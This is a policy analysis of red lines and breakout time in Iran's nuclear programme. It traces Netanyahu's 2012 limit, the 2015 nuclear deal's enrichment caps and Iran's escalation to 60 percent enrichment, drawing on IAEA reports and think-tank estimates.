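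Iran's civilian explanation accounted for only part of what it did. On 14 February it moved about 1,950 kg of low-enriched gas, nearly its whole stock, to the feed station of the pilot plant. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, noted that this was far more than the Tehran reactor needed. Production was slow at first, reaching 25.1 kg of 20 percent gas by September 2010, but in December 2011 Iran began making it at Fordow as well. By then the head of its atomic energy organization had spoken of building four or five more research reactors, which would also need fuel. Still, by November 2012 Iran had delivered ten fuel items containing 20 percent uranium to the Tehran reactor, according to the IAEA report in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2012). A government that wanted to treat the whole stock as bomb material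 therefore had to account for the part going into a medical reactor.

The sixth resolution followed four months after the move to 20 percent, and sanctions later cut into Iran's oil exports. Meanwhile, the practical demands on Iran shrank. By 2012 the six powers negotiating with Iran (the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany) were seeking an interim arrangement in which Iran would stop enriching to 20 percent, suspend work at Fordow and send its 20 percent uranium abroad (Asculai 2012, *Can a Red Line be Drawn on Iran?*). The main plant at Natanz, which had 10,414 centrifuges and was enriching to less than 5 percent, could keep running in the meantime. Low enrichment was no longer the first thing the powers wanted stopped, though nobody had announced that it was acceptable.

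### A weapon or a capability

In September 2012, President Barack Obama described his red line as Iran having the bomb itself: "we're not going to accept Iran having a nuclear weapon". He thought there would be time to act. In a March 2012 interview quoted by The Washington Post (2012), he said he expected US intelligence to give "a pretty long lead time" if Iran tried to build one.

His officials never defined the point at which Iran would have a weapon. They came closest at a Senate hearing in January 2012, when James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called enrichment to 90 percent "a pretty good indicator" of Iran's seriousness. In *The Thin Red Line*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Tandler (2012) objected that singling out that number implied the administration would tolerate any enrichment below 90 percent, at whatever pace and scale, and perhaps warhead design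 too, since officials named no comparable indicator for that. Tandler inferred this policy from scattered remarks, and the real one was classified, but Iran's leaders also had to rely on officials' public statements.

She also found the threatened penalty vague. When Iran threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the world's oil, General Martin Dempsey, the top US military officer, said plainly that American forces would reopen it. He said the United States was determined to prevent Iran from getting nuclear weapons, but that this "doesn't mean dropping bombs necessarily".

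Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, wanted an earlier limit, and on 27 September 2012 he drew a red line across a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly. In *The Red Line*, the published text of the speech, he applied the limit to enrichment because an air force can find and bomb large centrifuge plants, whereas Iran could make a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom. He divided enrichment into low, medium and high stages and put the line just before the end of the medium stage, when Iran would have enough 20 percent uranium for one bomb if it enriched the material further. At the rate Iran was then enriching, he expected it to reach that point by the following spring or summer.

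Netanyahu did not say what Israel would do if Iran crossed the line. The Forward's *Netanyahu Calls for ‘Clear Red Line’ on Iran* reported that he seemed to be backing away from an imminent attack. He aimed much of the speech at persuading Washington to adopt the same limit.

He also gave no quantity. Israeli officials later put it at 240 kg of 20 percent gas, while BICOM, a British group that promotes understanding of Israel, used about 225 kg. The amount needed depends on how much of the U-235 a plant recovers. If it recovered all of it, one significant quantity would take 125 kg of 20 percent uranium, or about 185 kg of gas. With 240 kg, the operator can leave nearly a quarter of the U-235 behind. "Enough for one bomb" could therefore mean anything from 185 to 240 kg. BICOM estimated that Iran produced about 15 kg a month, so the difference amounts to more than three months of production.

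Hymans and Gratias (2013), in *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold*, trace the disagreement between Netanyahu and Obama to different assumptions about whether Iran would test a bomb. Netanyahu's red line implicitly assumes that Iran would build bombs without testing one, as Israel is thought to have done. Nobody could then be sure Iran was unarmed once it had the material, so it would be prudent to stop it before that point. Obama's red line implicitly assumes that Iran would test first, in which case the lack of a test would be good evidence that it had no bomb.

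Hymans and Gratias think the second is much more likely. Of the ten states they count as having acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel almost certainly put them into service untested. It reportedly had data from French tests and an American government willing to keep quiet. Having the material also did not guarantee a working weapon. The Clinton and George W. Bush administrations credited North Korea with one or two bombs because of its plutonium, but its first test, in 2006, fizzled. To judge Iran's habits, Hymans and Gratias compiled a list of 35 tests of its ballistic missiles and space rockets between 1998 and 2012, six of which they class as failures. Iran tested minor modifications as well as new designs, often on national holidays or just before negotiations. They doubt that such a government would rely on a warhead it had never tested or keep quiet about one that worked.

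This argument is good on when Iran would have a weapon it trusted, but weaker on when other states could still prevent one, which was Netanyahu's stated concern. Hymans and Gratias cite evidence that Pakistan had no operational bombs until after its 1998 tests. But Pakistani officials were refusing to destroy their existing bomb cores soon after the 1991 Gulf War, so a limit at testing would have left the country free to keep cores for seven years. Robert Gates, Obama's first defense secretary, asked how anyone would tell if Iran stopped just short of assembling a weapon, and said, "I don't actually know how you would verify that."

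### Lines that moved

Israel had set several limits before Netanyahu's. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, listed them in *Red Lines in the Sand*, published in Foreign Policy two weeks after the speech. In 2004 Prime Minister Ariel Sharon set the limit at the technical capability to run an enrichment plant. As Iran approached that point, his defense minister moved the limit to enrichment itself. In 2006, once Iran was enriching, Sharon's successor, Ehud Olmert, moved it to enrichment "beyond a limited number of cascades". Later warnings concerned a stock of low-enriched uranium large enough for one bomb, then for six, then enrichment to 20 percent, and then 20 percent enrichment at Fordow. Iran passed each of these limits, and Israel did not attack.

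Ephraim Asculai, a researcher at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argued in The American Interest's *Why Red Lines Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* (2012) that when a government redraws a red line instead of enforcing it, Iran and the Gulf states that depend on American protection take the next one less seriously. One of his examples was the "zone of immunity", an Israeli term for the point at which Fordow would be too well protected to destroy from the air. Iran began enriching there, and Israel did not attack.

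The list is the best evidence so far that gradual progress weakens limits. It should be discounted somewhat, because many of the items were warnings by different officials who called a step "unacceptable" or a "point of no return" without committing Israel to any response. Neither Allison nor Asculai shows that Iran's leaders drew the conclusion the two men feared, though it would have been a natural one.

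Asculai also doubted the American limit. If it meant enriching beyond 20 percent, Iran could offer excuses for crossing it, such as needing fuel for naval reactors. Iran might also cross it without anyone knowing what had happened. In May 2012 the IAEA reported finding particles at Fordow enriched to as much as 27 percent. Iran replied that such overshoots can happen for technical reasons outside the operator's control, and the agency was still investigating that summer. Asculai asked his readers to suppose that this had been a real dash for a bomb. Governments would have had to work out when it had begun and how long they had left before the inspectors had finished investigating.

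Asculai's September paper suggested a deadline instead. The powers would give Iran a date by which to accept the interim demands on 20 percent uranium and Fordow, and threaten military action if it did not. The advantage of a deadline is that Iran could not creep up to it in small steps. However, governments can postpone one, and Asculai doubted that the United States would issue such an ultimatum before its November election.

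Michael Singh, a former White House official, thought Netanyahu needed more than one limit. His *Defining Our Red Lines* (Singh, 2012) listed ways Iran could get around a single one. Iran could enrich small batches to a higher level without first accumulating a bomb's worth of 20 percent uranium, and an Iranian legislator had already talked of enriching to 60 percent for submarines. It could also keep stockpiling low-enriched uranium while perfecting better centrifuges, gradually restrict inspectors, or build a secret plant. Singh wanted limits on all of these, announced or private. Those limits would close the gaps, but they would also create more minor violations that a government must either punish or overlook, which is how Asculai thought credibility was lost.

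Singh also noticed that Iran controlled how fast it approached the line. It could speed up by running more centrifuges, or slow down by turning some of its 20 percent gas into a form that centrifuges cannot use.

### Gas into oxide

Iran was already doing this at a plant in Isfahan, which turned the gas into uranium oxide, a powder used to make fuel plates for the Tehran reactor. The process is reversible. But the Arms Control Association's *The November 2012 IAEA Report on Iran and Its Implications* estimated that turning fuel plates back into gas would take several months, and thought Iran was unlikely to manage it without the IAEA noticing. The IAEA's figures, including those in its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013), show the effect on the stock:

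| IAEA report | 20 percent gas produced since 2010 | Still available as gas | Converted, assigned to conversion or diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 kg | 91 kg | 98 kg |
| November 2012 | 233 kg | 135 kg | 98 kg |
| May 2013 | 324 kg | 182 kg | 142 kg |
| August 2013 | 373 kg | 186 kg | 187 kg |

(The 2013 figures count some gas at the conversion plant as still available, which the 2012 figures do not.)

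Iran would have passed 240 kg before the end of 2012 if it had converted none of its gas. If it had stopped assigning gas to conversion in November 2012, it would have passed 240 kg around June 2013, within the period Netanyahu had predicted. Instead, in the three months before the August 2013 report, it produced 48.5 kg but let its gas stock grow by only 3.8 kg.

It is less clear whether the speech caused this. Iran had assigned the first 96 kg to conversion before Netanyahu spoke. Inter Press Service, a news agency, calculated from IAEA reports that Iran had fed 71 kg of it into the process by August and nearly 83 kg by 26 September, the day before the speech. In the first weeks after the speech Iran assigned no more, and the stock grew by almost half between the August and November reports. Conversion picked up again only as the stock approached 240 kg.

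That timing is what one would expect if Iran's government was watching the limit and had no reason to convert more while it was far below it. Iran may also have converted material because it wanted fuel plates, or because, as Singh describes, it tended to ease off when pressure built up. But the reactor's needs alone probably don't explain why Iran converted half of everything it made. The more conciliatory president, Hassan Rouhani, can't account for much of it either, since he took office only in August 2013. Most likely, Iran wanted to avoid an attack and tighter sanctions, and Netanyahu's number gave it a convenient limit to stay under. Israel's threat was also easier to believe than Reagan's had been, because Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 and had no alliance with Iran to protect.

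The line thus worked for what it covered. Iran stayed below it, whereas a theory of salami slicing would predict that Iran would dispute the line's meaning or exceed it by a few kilograms. The conversion had a practical effect, because Iran would have needed months of detectable work before it could further enrich half of its 20 percent uranium.

The rest of the programme grew over the same period. Between November 2012 and August 2013, Iran increased the number of first-generation centrifuges at its main Natanz plant from 10,414 to 15,416. It also installed 1,008 centrifuges of a more advanced model there but had not yet started using them. Its stock of gas enriched to less than 5 percent rose from about 5,300 kg to nearly 6,800 kg. Most of the new capacity was idle. Iran was running 54 cascades of the older machines in the main plant at both dates, and at Fordow it was using 4 of 16 cascades.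 But it could have switched on many of the idle machines to make the material for a bomb faster. Netanyahu had chosen his limit to guarantee some weeks or months of warning, which a fixed number of kilograms could not do while the number of centrifuges kept rising.

"Evaded" is therefore only partly the right word. Iran was installing centrifuges well before the speech and would probably have continued without it, and Netanyahu's line did not prohibit them. Iran did not cross the line, but it shortened its path to a bomb by means the line did not cover, so the line was incomplete in Altman and Miller's terms. The first agreement negotiators reached with Iran, in November 2013, also limited its centrifuges and low-enriched uranium.

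## 2013–2018: the nuclear deal and the one-year breakout margin

Each earlier limit that governments set for Iran marked a point it was not to pass, such as any enrichment at all or one bomb's worth of 20 percent uranium. For the nuclear deal of July 2015, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), negotiators first decided that they wanted a year's warning, then looked for a set of limits that would keep Iran at least a year from having the material for a bomb.

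### The interim agreement

Iran and the six powers reached a temporary agreement in Geneva on 24 November 2013. Under the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), Iran stopped enriching above 5 percent for a renewable six months. It agreed to keep half of its 20 percent uranium as oxide for the Tehran reactor's fuel, to dilute the rest to 5 percent or less, and not to build a line for turning the oxide back into gas. It could not install more centrifuges or start the idle ones, and inspectors got daily access to Natanz and Fordow. In return, the powers suspended some sanctions and stopped trying to reduce Iran's oil sales further.

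The freeze on centrifuges closed the main gap in Netanyahu's red line. By the time of the 2015 deal, Iran no longer held any 20 percent uranium as gas. Even so, Albright and Burkhard estimate in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* that the 2013 interim agreement lengthened the breakout time by only about a month or less, from at least 1.0–1.6 months to at least 1.9–2.2. Iran still had over 18,000 first-generation (IR-1) centrifuges and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough for a fairly quick breakout without any 20 percent material.

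The powers also gave up on zero enrichment. The agreement provided for a final deal with a "mutually defined enrichment programme" and limits on its level, capacity, sites and stocks. The two sides still had to negotiate how large the programme could be.

### Working back from a year

US negotiators had instructions to push breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), written by a former US nuclear official. The article compares the quantities that determine breakout time to sliders, since negotiators could let Iran keep more uranium if it gave up some centrifuges, or the reverse, without changing the one-year breakout time. This made breakout time useful in bargaining, because negotiators could use it to compare very different packages.

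| | Iran in November 2013 | Under the 2015 deal | Duration of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment level | about 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Enriched uranium, as gas | 7,154 kg below 5%, 196 kg at 20% | 300 kg at up to 3.67% | 15 years |
| Installed IR-1 centrifuges | 18,472 | 6,104, of which 5,060 enriching | 10 years |
| Installed second-generation (IR-2m) centrifuges | 1,008 | none in production | 10 years |
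| Enrichment sites | Natanz and Fordow | Natanz only | 15 years |

Most of these figures come from *3. Uranium*, a chapter of a Harvard Belfer Center guide to the deal. Iran also agreed to redesign its unfinished reactor at Arak so that it would produce little plutonium.

The limits give a breakout time of roughly a year, using the arithmetic from the start of this report. Producing one significant quantity from natural uranium takes 5,360 SWU. An IR-1 does about 1 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them would need 12.7 months. Starting from the permitted stock would shorten this. The 300 kg of gas contains 203 kg of uranium, and enriching that uranium to 3.67 percent has already taken about 940 SWU, at 4.65 SWU per kilogram. The remaining 4,420 SWU would take the same centrifuges 10.5 months.

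Each row of the next table relaxes one limit and leaves the others in place, except the last row, which adds to the change in the row above. Like the earlier figures, these assume ideal cascades that can be reconfigured without delay.

| Change | Work left | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,420 SWU | 10.5 months |
| Stock of 600 kg instead of 300 kg | 3,470 SWU | 8.2 months |
| Stock of 1,240 kg, enough for one bomb | 1,460 SWU | 3.5 months |
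| Stock of 300 kg, but enriched to 20% | 430 SWU | 1 month |
| Iran reinstalls stored IR-1s at two cascades a month | 4,420 SWU | 8.2 months |
| It also reinstalls its IR-2ms within three months | 4,420 SWU | 6 months |

No single limit would have kept Iran a year from breakout. If the deal had capped only the enrichment level, Iran could have stockpiled 3.67 percent uranium until breakout was three or four months away. A cap on only the stockpile would have let it enrich the same 300 kg to 20 percent. The restriction on sites is not part of the breakout calculation, but it made it easier for other governments to respond in that time by moving all enrichment from the mountain site at Fordow to Natanz, which was easier to watch and bomb.

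To stay under the 300 kg stock limit, Iran also had to keep diluting or selling gas, because 5,060 IR-1s running at full capacity would produce about 130 kg a month. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) warned that a breakout might begin with a late shipment or a pretended fault in a conversion plant. Two months of such excuses would bring Iran two months closer to a bomb, but most of the one-year margin would remain, and inspectors would have seen the stock growing.

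### Was it really a year?

The 12-month figure depended on which centrifuges Iran would take out of storage. The deal required Iran to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges but not to destroy them. Albright and Burkhard calculate 12.4 months if Iran reinstalled only IR-1s. This is longer than the estimate for ideal cascades because real ones waste some of their capacity. Their estimate falls to seven or eight months if Iran also reinstalled its 1,000 or so IR-2ms, which they thought more likely because the IR-2ms were better machines. Officials at the US Department of Energy told one of the two analysts more than once that the government's figure excluded the IR-2ms.

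Estimates also differed on how fast Iran could reinstall its centrifuges. At two cascades a month, the rate in the table, reinstalling all the stored IR-1s would take about three years. A Belfer Center policy brief found it plausible that Iran could have every machine running again within 45 days, as Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organization, had warned. Iran could then break out in three months or less, even starting from natural uranium.

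Alan Kuperman, a critic of the deal, also estimated a breakout time of three months in the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, which appeared a week before the parties finished negotiating. He halved the one-year estimate because he thought a bomb needed only 13 kg of weapons-grade uranium. He cut the remaining six months by a third because Iran could turn some of its 20 percent oxide back into gas, and subtracted another month because it could reinstall centrifuges. Graham Allison and Gary Samore, whom he was answering, replied that only an expert could build a bomb with so little material, and that inspectors would immediately notice Iran reconnecting centrifuges.

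Kuperman's first step is misleading as a criticism of the deal. If a bomb takes half as much uranium, Iran's breakout time was about half as long both before and after the deal, so the deal still multiplied it several times over. The final text dealt with much of his second point, since the only 20 percent uranium Iran could keep outside the cap was in reactor fuel, and plants for converting that fuel back into gas were banned for 15 years. His point about stored centrifuges is the strongest of the three. Seven or eight months is probably a fairer estimate than twelve, though still three times what Iran needed before.

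It is also not obvious why the margin should have been a year. The United States considered a year long enough to organize a diplomatic or military response, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank. Lebovic objected that American forces could get into position to attack known sites much sooner, while new sanctions would need well over a year to work. He thought asking for so much time suggested that Washington was unsure whether it would act at all.

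### Secret plants

US intelligence agencies thought that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely use secret plants than the ones inspectors visited every day. Extra months of breakout time at Natanz did not directly reduce that risk, so the deal provided for inspections of the whole supply chain. According to the Arms Control Association, IAEA inspectors could visit the enrichment plants and also places that held no nuclear material but supported the programme, such as centrifuge workshops. To enrich in secret, Iran would have needed a hidden supply of uranium and centrifuges as well as a hidden plant.

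Inspectors could not be sure they had started with a full count of Iran's centrifuges. Before the deal, Iran had installed six cascades of IR-2m centrifuges and prepared the floor for twelve more. Albright and Burkhard note that nobody outside Iran established how many centrifuges it had built for those twelve. They estimate that a secret plant with 3,000 IR-2ms could turn low-enriched uranium into enough material for a bomb in about three months. But that would take about four times as much low-enriched uranium as the deal let Iran keep, so Iran would have had to produce the rest without inspectors noticing.

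The parties did less to prevent work on the bomb itself. Section T of the deal prohibited it, but Levite (2021), in *Can a Credible Nuclear Breakout Time With Iran Be Restored?*, points out that they never implemented that section. He wanted inspectors to actively monitor compliance, including at suspected sites. Gates had worried about the same problem.

### Research and expiry dates

The limits on centrifuges were due to loosen after ten years, and the limits on uranium were due to end after fifteen. Meanwhile, Iran could develop better centrifuges. It had to dismantle its large test cascades, but it could keep testing small numbers of its most advanced models, the IR-6 and IR-8. From the end of the eighth year, it could also make up to 200 of each annually, without rotors. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Analysis* argued that this would give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as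 the first ten years ended.

Iran gave the IAEA the timetable for years 11 to 13 in a plan that the parties did not publish, but the Associated Press obtained it in 2016. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), written by analysts who had also seen the plan, reports that Iran would replace its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 better machines, raising capacity steadily from about 5,000 to about 12,500 SWU a year. It estimates breakout time at the end of year 13 at four months. The arithmetic used above gives 4.2 months for 4,420 SWU at that capacity. The plan contradicts the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, which defended the deal and had stated that capacity would stay the same in those years.

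Breakout time would therefore have shrunk gradually, with the consent of the governments that had wanted the one-year margin. *3. Uranium* projected that it would be between a few weeks and three months by year 15. Supporters answered that Iran could reach that point much sooner without a deal. The critics' better argument was about what would happen afterwards. Albright (2015) was neutral on whether Congress should accept the deal, but in his Senate testimony, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, he doubted that the United States would still have as much leverage in ten or fifteen years. He gave the example of North Korea, which signed a nuclear agreement with Washington in 1994 and was building weapons ten years later.

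### Capabilities and intentions

Lebovic thought supporters and critics of the deal were arguing about centrifuges and inspection rules when they really disagreed about what Iran wanted. Critics who worried about cheating assumed Iran was in such a hurry for a bomb that it would take great risks, but when they attacked the expiry dates, they assumed it was patient enough to wait 15 years. Supporters defended exceptionally strict limits on the grounds that Iran might take great risks to get a bomb, yet they accepted that the limits would lapse and didn't explain what would have changed by then. Some hoped that trade and a growing middle class would moderate Iran, but Lebovic asked why its leaders would give up a goal just as it came within reach.

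He cited the end of the Cold War as an example of how much intentions matter. American hawks stopped fearing a Soviet attack once Moscow accepted intrusive inspections and deep cuts in the late 1980s, although the structure of the Soviet nuclear force had changed little.

This criticism applies well to the debate about expiry, where everything did depend on what Iran would want in 2030, but it is less convincing about the first ten years. Governments need a margin because they do not know what the other side intends and may find out late. Lebovic himself calls intentions "opaque and variable" and accepts that strict limits are better than lax ones. The documents that Israeli agents stole from Tehran in 2018 show how hard it is to judge intentions. They recorded a pre-2004 plan for an initial five nuclear weapons. Levite takes Iran's careful preservation of them as proof that its interest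 never really went away. But a government might keep old designs without deciding to use them, and the archive was not evidence that Iran had exceeded the deal's limits on uranium.

### Compliance and withdrawal

The powers made sanctions relief conditional on the IAEA confirming that Iran had made the required cuts, and the deal took effect on 16 January 2016. If Iran later broke the deal, any party could take the matter to the Security Council, where UN sanctions would return automatically unless the council agreed to block them. As with the Pressler Amendment, the penalty would take effect if nobody acted. But it would be a drastic response to a small violation, and Albright urged Congress to require a graduated list of responses for "incremental cheating".

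Iran tested some of the deal's limits. It slightly exceeded the heavy water limit twice in 2016 and, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, appeared to be making, or trying to make, more centrifuge parts than it needed for repairs. The deal required production to be "consistent" with Iran's enrichment plan but did not define the word. The parties also exempted some enriched uranium from the 300 kg cap without disclosing how much. In *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, a review after two years, Chin and Lincy (2017) found Iran "largely adhering" to the broad nuclear restrictions but pressing against some of them.

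None of this brought Iran noticeably closer to a bomb. The disputes were mostly about loosely worded or minor provisions, while the main limits on uranium held, as Altman and Miller's theory would predict for precise, verifiable limits. This also counts against the idea that a state will always creep past an arbitrary number, since 3.67 percent and 300 kg were both arbitrary. But Iran was receiving sanctions relief for staying within the limits, so we cannot separate the effect of clear numbers and inspections from the effect of the relief. The record is also short, because the United States left the deal after 28 months, long before Iran's capacity was due to grow.

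President Donald Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Supporters of withdrawal hoped that economic pressure would force Iran to accept a broader and longer deal, an option Lebovic had described two years earlier. Iran did not immediately expand its programme. In January 2019, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, still put Iran's breakout time at about a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). In July 2019, almost 14 months after the US withdrawal, the IAEA first reported that Iran had more enriched uranium than the deal allowed.

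## 2018–2023: Iran's steps from 3.67 to 60 percent

In May 2019, a year after the United States left the nuclear deal, Iran began to abandon the deal's limits in stages. Within two years it was enriching to 60 percent, higher than it had ever gone. In early 2023 a US defense official told Congress that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in 12 days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). The inspectors' reports only partly support reading these steps as salami slicing, because Iran gave notice of most of them, some were large, and several followed an attack or a censure.

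### The first breaches

Iran's first breach of the deal was small. On 1 July 2019 the IAEA found that Iran had 205.0 kg of enriched uranium, against a limit of 202.8 kg (the uranium in 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas). On 7 July Iran told the agency it would enrich to up to 5 percent instead of 3.67. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019), Iran put the actual level at about 4.5 percent the next day, and monitors at Natanz confirmed that it was over the limit. In November Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow, where the deal had banned it.

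The summer's breaches hardly changed breakout time. After the inspectors' August report, USIP, a research institute funded by the US Congress, judged that the breaches were reversible and too small to make a significant difference. Even if Iran had enriched its whole permitted stock to 4.5 percent, the breakout time under the deal would have fallen only from 10.5 months to about 9.7.

Iran probably wanted its breaches to provoke a response from other governments, whereas a state that is salami slicing hopes each step will pass without one. The Arms Control Association interprets the first breaches as an attempt to push the United States back into the deal, which would explain why Iran chose steps it could quickly undo.

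The United States had little left to threaten short of force. It had reimposed its sanctions while Iran was still complying, so Iran could no longer avoid them by staying within the limits. The other parties could have brought back UN sanctions, but that was a drastic answer to a couple of kilograms, as Albright had warned in 2015. Those sanctions had still not returned in August 2024, when FDD's *Deterring Iran’s Dash to the Bomb* (2024) urged Washington to work with Britain, France and Germany to trigger them. (FDD is the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.)

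### Twenty percent

In late 2020, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a scientist who had played a critical role in Iran's weapons programme before 2003. In December, Iran passed a law to expand its nuclear work and restrict inspections. It notified the IAEA on 31 December and began enriching uranium to 20 percent at Fordow on 4 January 2021, as the IAEA reported that day in *Iran Begins Enriching Uranium to 20 Percent at Fordow* (2021).

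A spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organization called the start of 20 percent enrichment at Fordow part of a "strategic action to lift sanctions" and said it had taken 12 hours, according to *20% Uranium Enrichment Started in Fordow Facility* (2021), from the state news agency IRNA. Iran also insisted, in remarks carried by SpaceWar, that its measures were "fully reversible" if every party complied with the deal. Joe Biden was due to become president in less than three weeks and had expressed willingness to return to diplomacy, so Iran had good reason to take steps it could later trade away. In remarks quoted in Dawn's *Iran confirms it is enriching uranium to 20pc at Fordow*, the outgoing Trump administration called the step "nuclear extortion" and predicted that it would fail, but named no penalty.

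In February the Institute for Science and International Security put breakout time at 3.1 months, according to the news digest Daily Alert. Two years earlier the US estimate had been about a year. The main cause of this fall must have been the low-enriched uranium that Iran had accumulated since mid-2019, by then enough for two bombs. By the earlier calculation, one bomb's worth was enough to cut breakout time to 3.5 months even under the deal's other limits. The 20 percent uranium can't explain much of the fall, because Iran had been producing it for only seven weeks, with 1,044 first-generation centrifuges.

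Routine production, a few kilograms at a time, had therefore used up most of the one-year margin before Iran had made much 20 percent uranium. This is the best example of gradual erosion in the sequence, and it attracted less attention than the change in enrichment level did.

The December law also required Iran to stop the additional inspections it had accepted under the deal. From 23 February 2021, inspectors lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges, though they could still visit the enrichment plants regularly. Cameras kept recording in the workshops, but Iran withheld the footage from the IAEA. In June 2022, after the agency's board censured Iran in a separate dispute over undeclared nuclear activity, Iran had the agency remove 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment.

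### Sixty percent

On 11 April 2021, sabotage cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges, and Iran blamed Israel. Two days later, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it would enrich to 60 percent (IAEA, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2021). By 17 April it had started, using two cascades of advanced centrifuges at the Natanz pilot plant, and it declared an enrichment level of 55.3 percent (IAEA, follow-up report of the same title, 2021). Within days it had cut back to one cascade (Murphy, *Iran Cuts Number of Centrifuges Enriching Uranium to 60% Purity*, 2021).

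Iranian officials said the step was a response to the sabotage and that they needed the uranium to make medical isotopes. By February 2023, Iran had put only 1.6 kg of 60 percent uranium into targets for the Tehran research reactor and was holding 87.5 kg as gas, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023).

Going from 20 to 60 percent was a large jump, but at first it involved very little uranium. At the pilot plant's rate in the winter of 2022–23, producing the 42 kg required for one bomb would have taken about 13 months. This made the step hard to justify punishing by force, since an attacker on the day Iran reached 60 percent would have been going to war over a trivial quantity. The case for acting grew stronger as the stock grew, but by then Iran had been enriching to 60 percent for months and there was no new event to react to.

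The move unsettled the indirect talks on reviving the deal, according to Arab News' *Iran has enriched uranium to up to 63 percent purity, IAEA says*. The talks continued until they stalled in August 2022 (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Chief Sounds Alarm on Iran Nuclear Progress*). Brewer and Miller estimated breakout time in December 2021 at about a month, down from 3.1 months before the move.

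In another resolution in November 2022, the IAEA's board told Iran to explain uranium at three sites (Institute for Science and International Security, 2023). That month Iran began making 60 percent enriched uranium at Fordow as well, which more than doubled its output. By the spring of 2023 it was producing enough for one bomb about every five months.

Iran escalated after an assassination, after sabotage and after two censures. It's hard to tell how much these events caused the escalation and how much they gave Iran an occasion for steps it already wanted to take. In April 2021 it needed only four days to start enriching to 60 percent in cascades it already had, so it must have been fairly well prepared. Either way, mild penalties did not stop Iran from escalating. It may have lost some centrifuges to sabotage, but it was enriching to a higher level afterward.

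### The particles near 84 percent

The 60 percent uranium at Fordow came from two connected cascades of IR-6 centrifuges, one of Iran's more advanced models. One cascade had modified pipework that made it easier to rearrange. Inspectors made an unannounced visit on 16 January 2023, and later that day Iran changed how the cascades were connected without declaring the change. Inspectors discovered it on another unannounced visit five days later. Samples they took on 22 January contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent.

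Iran attributed the particles to "unintended fluctuations" that occurred either when it started 60 percent production or replaced a feed cylinder. Enrichment levels do overshoot. Samples from April 2021 had contained uranium at up to 63 percent, and Iran had given a similar explanation for the 27 percent particles at Fordow in 2012. But Reuters noted in a report in the Daily Maverick that this overshoot was relatively large.

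Inspectors tested the cylinder that had been collecting the product and found its contents were still enriched to no more than 60 percent. According to the IAEA's next *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), the agency wrote to Iran on 30 March that the information Iran had provided was "not inconsistent" with its explanation, and that the agency had no further questions at that stage. The agency had found no indication that Iran was accumulating anything above 60 percent. The cautious phrase "not inconsistent" doesn't rule out a brief, deliberate experiment.

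The agency inspected Fordow more often after this, but it did not treat the particles as a breakout. The inquiry took 67 days from the first sample to the letter, more than five times the American breakout estimate. This was the kind of delay Asculai had worried about in 2012. The episode was less alarming than that comparison suggests, since the inspectors found the rearranged cascades within five days. They also had about 70 of the 87.5 kg of 60 percent uranium under surveillance in storage, and would probably have noticed Iran taking it out. Still, anyone with a red line just above 60 percent would have had to decide whether a few particles crossed it.

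### Which limits carried a threat of force

No threat to use force if Iran enriched to 60 percent appears in the inspectors' reports, the 2023 press accounts of Israeli and American warnings, or the 2024 proposals for new red lines. Someone may have made one privately before April 2021. Noronha (2024) wanted to show how many barriers Iran had already passed, but the only declared red line he named among them in *Blocking the Breakout* was Netanyahu's from 2012. On this evidence, Iran's move to 60 percent does not show that a state can defy a specific military threat by advancing gradually.

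The limits that did exist were of different kinds:

| Limit | Who set it | What they threatened | What Iran did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67 percent, 300 kg of gas, no enrichment at Fordow | The 2015 deal | Return of UN sanctions | Exceeded all three in 2019 |
| One bomb's worth of 20 percent uranium | Netanyahu, publicly, 2012 | Force, by implication | Stayed below it in 2013, later passed it |
| Getting "too close for comfort" | US envoy, publicly, 2021 | Not to "sit idly by" | Impossible to say |
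| Anything above 60 percent | Israel, privately, by March 2023 | Possible military strike | Produced particles but no known stock |
| 90 percent | United States, privately, May 2023 | A "heavy price" | Had not crossed it by August 2024 |

Iran came closest to ignoring a military threat in these years when it crossed Netanyahu's 2012 red line. In February 2023 it held 434.7 kg of 20 percent uranium, or about 640 kg of gas, well above the 240 kg limit Israeli officials had once given. Israel did not attack. But Iran had stayed under the limit when the threat was recent, and it isn't clear that anyone still considered it in force a decade later. A senior Israeli official told Axios in March 2023 that the government was not then defining a public red line like the earlier one.

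Israel warned the United States and several European governments that enrichment above 60 percent could trigger a strike. The official explained that Israel had avoided naming 90 percent because Iran might then feel free to stockpile uranium just short of it. The lower threshold corrects the fault Tandler found in American statements in 2012, but Iran had already passed it by producing particles at 84 percent. The official said these particles were not meaningful because Iran had not accumulated any material at that level. In practice, then, the limit was on stockpiling uranium enriched above 60 percent, and the official did not say how much would exceed it.

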